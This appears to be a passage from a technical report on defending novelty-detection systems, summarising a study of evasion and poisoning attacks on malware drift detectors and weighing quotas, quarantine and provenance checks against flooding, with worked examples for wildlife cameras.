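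*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a classifier working alongside a detector of unfamiliar programs. Analysts inspect the 500 least familiar programs in each dataset, out of 6,212 in one and 4,103 in the other. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the malware is not among those 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data.

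In the first dataset, the largest alterations got at least 95 per cent of the malware past the classifier alone. When a detector called CADE was added, larger alterations could lower the success rate. CADE measures distance from the centre of each class, and heavily altered programs look unlike anything in training. Another detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious programs, so it can treat a very unusual program as typical if it lies far enough on the harmless side. The systems in this report that compare inputs with class centres are closer to CADE, which may give them some protection against heavily altered inputs.

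Checking labels did not stop poisoning in these tests. In the first dataset, adding only 100 correctly labelled harmless programs with a hidden pattern to the training data let 87 to 100 per cent of malware with the same pattern pass the classifier. Adding more of these programs sometimes made the attack less effective when a detector was in use. The researchers did not test flooding, but a fixed quota seems vulnerable to it, since 500 strange but harmless programs could push a new malware family out of the queue.

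### What the defences cost real new classes

Capping the number of new classes limits memory use and reviewers' workload, but an attacker can then delay real classes by flooding the system with false candidates. Suppose a system opens at most five classes a day, chosen at random from that day's candidates, and five real new classes appear each day. Without an attack, all five open. If an attacker adds 95 false candidates each day, only one real class opens every four days on average.

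Kloft and Laskov suggest quarantining new training data for a period such as 24 hours and measuring the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. If the rate exceeds a limit, which they set at 0.5 per cent in their tests, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. A busy website provides enough data for this in a day, but a wildlife camera might need weeks. A natural change such as nightfall can also trigger the rule, which would stop the camera learning just when nocturnal species appear.

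A system can reduce the drawbacks of quarantine by acting on an input before learning from it. It could block an unfamiliar program immediately and wait a day before opening a family for it, although this would also block harmless new software. A buffer imposes a similar delay, but an attacker who knows how many similar inputs it requires before opening a class can send that many.

Provenance checks, which none of these experiments tested, would count independent sources instead of inputs. They would be weak where one person can pose as many sources, and Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that anyone can upload files to the shared platforms that supply training data. Cameras that one organisation controls are harder to fake, but the checks would delay new classes for rare species. Suppose each of ten cameras independently has a 5 per cent chance of recording a species in a given month. At least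 one camera would record it in 40 per cent of months, but two or more would do so in only 9 per cent. Requiring records from two cameras in the same month would raise the average wait for a new class from two and a half months to nearly a year.
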